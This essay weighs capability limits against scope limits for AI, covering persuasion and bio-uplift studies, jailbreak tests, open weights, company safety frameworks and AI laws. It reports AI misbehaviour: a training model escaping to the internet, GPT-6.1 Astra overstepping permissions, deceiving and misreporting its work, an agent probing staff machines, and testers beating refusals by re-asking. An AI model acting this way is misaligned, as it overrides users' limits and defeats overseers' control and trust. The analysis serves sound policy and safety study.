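Hackenburg and colleagues also traced the AI systems' advantage to volume. The systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI systems were held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over a group of specially coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. An operator could impose the same cap without changing the model, but the capped systems were still as persuasive as the best humans in the study, and an operator can run thousands of them at once.

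### Help with laboratory work

Unlike persuasion, making a biological weapon requires physical skill from the reader, which may explain why the best trial of AI help in a laboratory found so little effect.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

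This isn't strong evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end of that range makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

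The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and novices may lack the knowledge to spot such errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill with them are changing.

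Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, is more worrying. In June 2026, the company wrote that without its safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel ones, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

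The trial and the statement are compatible because they involve different models and different users. Hong and colleagues tested novices with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic was describing a newer model used by people with money and probably expertise. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's statement is a developer's judgement that no published trial has tested. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 5, a model far weaker at cyber tasks, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, and is uncertain how much it helps those who already have expertise. The two statements concern different groups, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from greater capability.

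### Mistakes in advice that people trust

Text can cause harm even when the user isn't malicious. One argument is that a popular model repeats the same error to everyone who asks, though this rests more on reasoning than on experiment.

Suppose 1,000 small firms need to know a tax deadline. If each asks its own accountant, and accountants are wrong 1% of the time, about ten firms file late. If they all ask the same model, and it is also wrong on 1% of such questions, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no firm files late and a 1% chance that all of them do.

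Suppose a better model is wrong on only 0.2% of such questions and attracts 10,000 firms. The expected number of late filings caused by the model rises from 10 to 20, and a single error can now affect ten times as many firms. But the 9,000 new firms presumably had advisers before, and if those advisers were wrong 1% of the time, late filings would fall overall. The remaining danger is that many firms will file late at once because of the same error. The number of users is part of scope, so an operator can reduce that danger by releasing a new version to a few users first.

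The other argument is that people stop checking advice once it is nearly always right. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch nine in ten of its errors, 1% of its answers do damage. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time and nobody checks, 2% of its answers do damage, which is twice the rate of the first model even though it makes a fifth as many errors.

Some evidence supports parts of this argument. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people using AI rated it less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, which fits the idea that visible errors keep users wary. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing errors they had no easy way to check. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated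 with persuasion as accurate ones. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, described earlier, people checked less after approving many prompts. But none of these studies tested the argument's central step by giving some people a more reliable adviser than others and measuring how often they checked.

### Limits on answers and on users

An operator can also restrict which answers a system gives and who receives them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that block certain questions and answers, and reserve the riskiest functions for vetted users. If scope includes these measures, the scope of a system that only produces text can be limited too.

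Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on high-risk requests, and said that without them the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

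These limits are improving but have not been fully reliable. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers tests that AISI published in December 2025, in which its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had grown from minutes to several hours over successive models. Several hours will deter a casual user but probably not the well-resourced actors in Anthropic's warning. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which is encouraging, though the company was assessing its own product.

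Filters work best when a dangerous answer looks different from a harmless one. Harmful persuasion is hard to filter because it often looks like harmless persuasion. A request for money for a real charity may differ from a scam only in where the money goes. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a model can't judge that without knowing a lot about the user. Filters can't catch a wrong tax deadline either, because neither the developer nor the user knows that it is wrong.

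If every refusal and filter counts as scope, then almost any precaution short of building a weaker model supports limiting scope first, simply because of how scope is defined. It is more useful to compare how reliable the limits have to be. A model that knows nothing useful about pathogens needs no filter for questions about them, while a filter on Mythos 5 has to work nearly every time. Greater capability therefore makes each filter failure more harmful, even if failures are no more frequent.

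### When the weights leave the developer

All these limits depend on someone controlling access to the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban a user, apply a filter to every copy or withdraw the model. Refusals trained into the model remain, but people with the weights can often remove them easily. AISI's testers didn't need to remove them, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Whoever holds the weights also decides how long the model runs and how many copies there are.

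AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and got about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a test network called The Last Ones. The network comparison is weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than short tasks. A full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, about half as much as with either Opus model.

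If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November 2026, between about March and June 2027. Haigh also expects open-weight models to reach this level of cyber ability during 2027, according to Diario TI. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed ones made in 2026. If they do, filters and vetted access on closed models will have given defenders only months of extra time.

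*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This weakens the claim that open weights are already the main problem. But misuse of closed models may also be easier to document, because a company can detect it on its own servers and nobody can do the same for a copy on a criminal's computer.

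Theft of the weights would have similar consequences to publishing them, although this is again an argument, not a reported case. A thief would get the model without its filters, and the developer might not know. The people most able to steal closely guarded weights would probably also be well resourced, the group that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could help most. Protecting the weights also means limiting access, but for staff and intruders rather than for the model.

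Open weights don't make accidents harder to prevent. A company that downloads a model to maintain its customer database loses the original developer's limits, but it can set its own, such as giving the model a read-only account and no access to the backups. Harm is harder to prevent when the operator is the person who intends it.

The remaining limits then depend on other people. An organisation can follow Haigh's advice to take services offline if they don't need the internet and to patch the rest within hours. In biology, a would-be attacker still needs materials and a working laboratory, which Hong and colleagues gave their participants. These limits may be enough against a model that finds only careless mistakes, but they are less reassuring against one that can break into Zero Energy, or where one success could cause an epidemic.

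A developer's last chance to act is before release, when it can withhold the weights or make the model less capable in dangerous fields. Withholding the weights denies users a model that they can run privately and adapt, and that nobody else can change. It may also be hard to reduce one dangerous ability without weakening useful ones. Anthropic thinks that whatever hacking skill Sonnet 5 has probably comes from its general abilities and not from special training. If so, a developer might have to make a model worse at ordinary programming to make it much worse at hacking.

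## Company rules that turn capability findings into limits on access

OpenAI and Anthropic test a model before release. If it does well enough on dangerous tasks, they usually restrict who can use the dangerous ability and how, rather than remove it from the model. The level of ability that triggers these restrictions is called a capability threshold.

### From a test result to a release decision

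OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and the Critical level if it could open a route with no precedent. OpenAI gets from a test result to a decision in four steps:

1. Measure. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software they have, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a lower bound.
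2. Compare. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and either rules on the level or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials.
3. Safeguard. Staff list the ways the harm could come about, choose safeguards against each and test how well they work.
4. Decide. The advisory group recommends release, more testing or different conditions. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

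A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one also needs them during development.

A finding about a model's capability triggers the safeguards, but most of them don't reduce that capability. OpenAI says that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It lists eight kinds of claim that staff can make to show that a model is safe enough, and only one of them, that the model can't carry out the harm by itself, depends on a lack of ability. The other seven include claims about refusals, monitoring, vetted users, restricted permissions and training the model to follow instructions.

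This rule is compatible with ExxonMobil's, which seems to be the reverse because it allows an agent more permission when its capability rating is higher. The two rules rate different abilities. ExxonMobil's reviewers check whether an agent is competent enough for its job, while OpenAI's check whether a model could do something that almost nobody should be doing.

The weakest part of the procedure is the standard for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI states no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Staff must set a target for each safeguard's effectiveness, but the overall test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

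### How OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI first used the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical-level hacking ability in the model. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

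OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

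OpenAI released Astra that month with this ability intact, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the full cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The public version therefore has to keep refusing forbidden cyber requests when users try to jailbreak it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts for abuse, so the actual risk may be much lower. But refusals alone would be a poor defence for a model at this level.

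The safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they might flag harmless tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a flagged task run through the API stops.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In the 2025 framework, it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a plan on 18 August. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run, four days before it confirmed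 the designation. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the new controls met a Critical standard, which the framework leaves OpenAI to judge. If they did not, it should have stopped all development of the model.

### One model under two names

Anthropic also released a model with two levels of access on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model and differ only in how strict their safeguards are, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations could get it at first. Apart from the separate names, the arrangement is much like OpenAI's.

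The earlier Fable 5 had something closer to a limit on capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically passed certain high-risk requests, including ones about hacking, biology and chemistry, to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that couldn't complete them. This has an advantage over refusing, because a user who talks Opus 4.8 into helping still gets only a weaker model's help. But the limit works only if the software recognises the request as risky. If a user disguises it well enough, Fable 5 answers.

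Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was a notable retreat, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that companies' policies share.

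OpenAI's framework also lets competition affect its safeguards, though less broadly. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Under either policy, two equally dangerous models could get different treatment depending on what a competitor has done.

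Anthropic also sets itself dated safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Meeting such a goal should strengthen Fable's filters, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop if they still aren't good enough.

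### When companies held back the system itself

OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed training or release. These delays look like the clearest cases of companies limiting capability, but the reasons for them were mixed.

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. During the pause, staff isolated training tasks more strictly, removed shared services that agents could attack, and extended monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

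The next pause followed a new escape on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

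Both pauses delayed more capable models, so they limited capability for a few weeks. But OpenAI set no ceiling on what the models could learn afterwards. It spent the time mostly on scope, and also on training the models to behave better. The September pause happened because a model had already got out, not because of a capability finding.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model. The Insider describes Control Room, a central service that must authorize the software running a model before it produces output. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. Staff or a monitoring model can halt a task within 35 seconds, which would have been fast enough to interrupt the days-long attack on Hugging Face but too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

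GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company responding to how a model tends to behave. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing the work. But it was worse at staying within its users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive and in some tests misreported what it had done. OpenAI treats the decision as separate from the September pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

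Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off. An agent should keep working when a task gets difficult but stop before it exceeds its authority, and Jain said the balance is hard to find. OpenAI was still looking for the cause, but training against laziness may also have taught GPT-6.1 to ignore limits. If so, making the model more useful made its disposition worse.

Capability tests can't detect a decline of this kind. In one test, the original GPT-6 Astra had never tried to get round a rejection by auto-review, software that checks an agent's proposed actions. A newer version can do worse on such tests while doing better on every capability test.

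Shelving GPT-6.1 did little to hold back capability. OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions of GPT-6 and planned to train it to behave better, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November and broke into AISI's hardened test network faster and more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra had. In October, OpenAI had rewritten its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, but admitted that current models didn't yet fully live up to the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

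Anthropic also held back, despite having dropped its pledge. At the end of November, it paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular risk. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can help with research on future ones. The wait limits scope by restricting what staff may use the model for, but it may also slow the growth of capability.

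Anthropic's existing rules apparently didn't require any of this. In October the company had announced plans for a separate policy on the pace of development, with a target date of 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Harm that thresholds don't cover

OpenAI designed its thresholds to prevent catastrophes. Under its framework, harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million, by far the largest in the five access incidents described earlier, is about 0.2% of $200 billion, the low end of that range. OpenAI also tracks only dangers that are new with frontier AI, which excludes accidental database deletion because people did that long before. It has other safeguards for smaller harms,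 but a model well below every threshold can still destroy a customer's business.

Persuasion also falls outside the thresholds. OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products. The finding that AI systems can out-persuade professional canvassers would therefore not trigger further safeguards under the framework.

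### Risks before release

Thresholds have also set only weak limits on what happens inside the company. Testing for a dangerous ability means switching off refusals and giving the model good tools, so the test itself is risky. The attack on Hugging Face came from such a test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and major training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It now monitors all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

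Ordinary staff use carries risks too. OpenAI replayed some internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared and searched its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

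By November 2026, OpenAI had changed its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". Including access is an improvement, because the same model is more dangerous when it is connected to the company's systems.

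Outsiders are starting to check some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and promised them "deep access" to its internal models and systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

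### What customers allow

A capability test gives the same result whether a customer later connects the model to a read-only account or an administrator's. OpenAI's framework calls for a new review if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers a model, such as by releasing the weights, but not if a customer pastes a password that gives the model more access into a project file.

The monitoring on Astra fills part of this gap, because it can stop an agent that seems to be exceeding its authority on a customer's system. A case like PocketOS would still be hard to stop. To prevent the deletion, a monitor would have had to detect within seconds that a token meant for managing web domains shouldn't be used to delete a storage volume.

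Developers' default settings also influence the permissions customers give their agents. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations, yet it made auto mode the default for many Claude users, which lets their agents do more without human approval. Both choices may be reasonable, but capability thresholds for hacking and weapons are a poor guide to whether an office agent should be allowed to delete files unattended.

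### A proposal to cap capability

At the end of November 2026, Altman, the head of OpenAI, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on capability itself. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want common standards to cap how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. The caps could rise as safety techniques improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Their argument is close to the critics' case against relying on scope, even though OpenAI sells the models.

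Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to pass a set capability level. For the first level, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable. The capability a developer is allowed to reach would then depend partly on how well it can enforce limits on the model's scope.

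Measuring the level would be difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on unusually large amounts of reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the caps or what role governments would play.

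## Laws that regulate uses and laws that regulate capable models

Governments could make a cap like OpenAI's binding, but legislators first have to decide which systems a rule covers. They can regulate any system put to a sensitive use, such as deciding who gets a loan, or they can regulate the developers of the most capable models, whatever customers do with those models. A law about uses usually depends on a system's purpose rather than on what its credentials let it access, so it isn't quite the same as a limit on scope.

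### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates both uses and capable models. Its rules on uses class a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose. According to the National Law Review, these purposes include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while an advanced coding agent with the administrator's password to a shop's database normally isn't.

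Several of the duties on high-risk systems concern scope. The provider must build the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee and stop it. The company that deploys it must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also become subject to the provider's duties. This could apply to many companies that use agents, since the same agent may do high-risk work, such as sorting CVs, as well as other work, such as repairing a database.

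The second track covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The heaviest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

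The second track, which regulates capable models, started first. Its rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that same day, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The EU already bans a few uses outright, but its main rules on risky uses will start more than two years after its rules on capable models.

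### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it learns from, according to a common rule of thumb. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just under the EU's threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which exceeds it.

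Legislators like to use training compute because a developer can calculate it in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act expects providers to know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. Capability tests come later, and their results depend on who runs them and how hard they try. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, so a compute threshold at least covers the right companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the developers of systemic-risk models as "a handful of companies".

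Compute fails as a measure of capability when developers learn to get more capability from the same amount. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet the model competed with leading models of its day. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when such improvements make it necessary. The threshold can also cover models that are less capable than their compute suggests, and their providers can contest the presumption with evidence of what the models can do, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

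Other failures of a compute threshold are harder to fix by moving the threshold. Training compute stays the same however long a model reasons afterwards, although OpenAI's agents used the unauthorised message board more at higher reasoning settings. It also doesn't measure a model's disposition. OpenAI describes the persistent internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold would probably cover both or neither. Training compute also doesn't change when a customer gives a model a password that gives it more access. It is a reasonable guide to whose models a government should examine, but a poor guide to what their developers or users should then have to do.

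### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California debated the same question in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required their developers to maintain a kill switch, undergo annual outside audits and determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it that September.

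One objection to the threshold in Newsom's (2024) *SB 1047 Veto Message* was that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That is a good argument against relying on compute, but not against regulating capability, because if small models can be that dangerous, a law about dangerous capabilities should cover more models.

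His other objection was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This is close to the reasoning behind the EU's first track. It is persuasive about accidents, because a large model can't do much damage by drafting a menu badly. It is less persuasive about the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because those could begin in places that don't look high-risk, such as a developer's test sandbox or a chat window where somebody asks for help with a pathogen.

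Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and still didn't consider the setting in which people use a model. The main change was that it dropped the requirements for a kill switch and compulsory audits. Lighter duties make an imprecise threshold easier to tolerate because they place less of a burden on developers whose harmless models cross it, but they do nothing about dangerous models that stay below it.

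### Three state laws with one threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became the template for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. All three cover "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be a systemic risk in Europe but falls outside all three laws.

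| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Takes effect | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 1 January 2026 | |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly; safety framework and independent audits from 2028 |

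Each law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the framework requirements in California and New York as identical.

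These laws make the companies' voluntary thresholds legally binding but don't set how strict the thresholds must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether or not the allegation is correct, a company that had promised less would have been harder to accuse. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

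The laws set a lower bar for catastrophe than OpenAI's framework. They define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. Even the $1 billion threshold is more than twice Knight Capital's loss.

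According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent third-party audits. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents. But the audit concerns compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois look a little like licences, because a large developer can't legally operate a frontier model there without one. They identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but the states don't have to approve the model.

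### Guidance that limits access directly

None of these laws requires least privilege for an ordinary agent, but official guidance comes closer. *SP 800-53*, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a least-privilege control that applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". The control was written for conventional software, but an agent that works through an employee's account fits the quoted description.

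In January 2026, Singapore published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they deploy it, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. These measures cover nearly all of the scope-first programme, and they apply to the company using the agent, however capable the underlying model is. But the framework is voluntary, and advice alone may not change much. In one of the surveys described earlier, most companies already agreed with limiting access, but far fewer had made it a main control.

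Finance has a binding version. Since 2010 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, whether a person or a program sends them. The SEC brought its case against Knight Capital under that rule. The rule didn't prevent the loss, because Knight broke it, but it had required the missing safeguard since two years before the accident and made one company clearly responsible for it. No AI law yet does the same for an agent that can delete a database.

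### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals, also in *AI as Normal Technology*, are the best-known alternative to regulating capable models. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights. Resilience means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the models.

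They doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation for long. The knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones supports this worry, because it suggests that licensing only the leading companies would delay the spread of new capabilities by just a few months.

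Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation could make society more fragile. If only a few companies were allowed to build powerful models, thousands of products would depend on them, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Defenders would also have fewer models to choose from.

Resilience is broader than the EU's list of high-risk uses. Much of it involves protecting what an attacker would go after, by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but it also allows rules on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 provides both. They object to laws that restrict who may have a capable model, but none of the three state laws does this.

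For accidents, laws that regulate uses put the duty on the company that connects an agent to its database. That company can restrict the agent's account far more easily than the model's developer can. But these laws are hard to enforce across many companies. If 10,000 businesses use an agent and 99% restrict it properly, a regulator still has to find the 100 that don't.

### The case for regulating capable models

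Supporters of regulating capable models start from that difficulty. A government can watch a handful of developers far more closely than all their customers, and one improvement to a model reaches every customer at once. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, says SB 53 is different because it puts duties on developers such as OpenAI and Google instead of on the businesses that deploy their tools.

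Some harms also have no deployer who could prevent them. A bank can restrict its own agents perfectly and still lose money to a criminal who runs a capable model on his own computer. If somebody uses a model's advice to make a pathogen, the people who fall ill had no say in the model's permissions. People harmed by an internal test also had no say, and only the developer can act. For these harms, a rule about uses applies either to somebody who will ignore it or to nobody.

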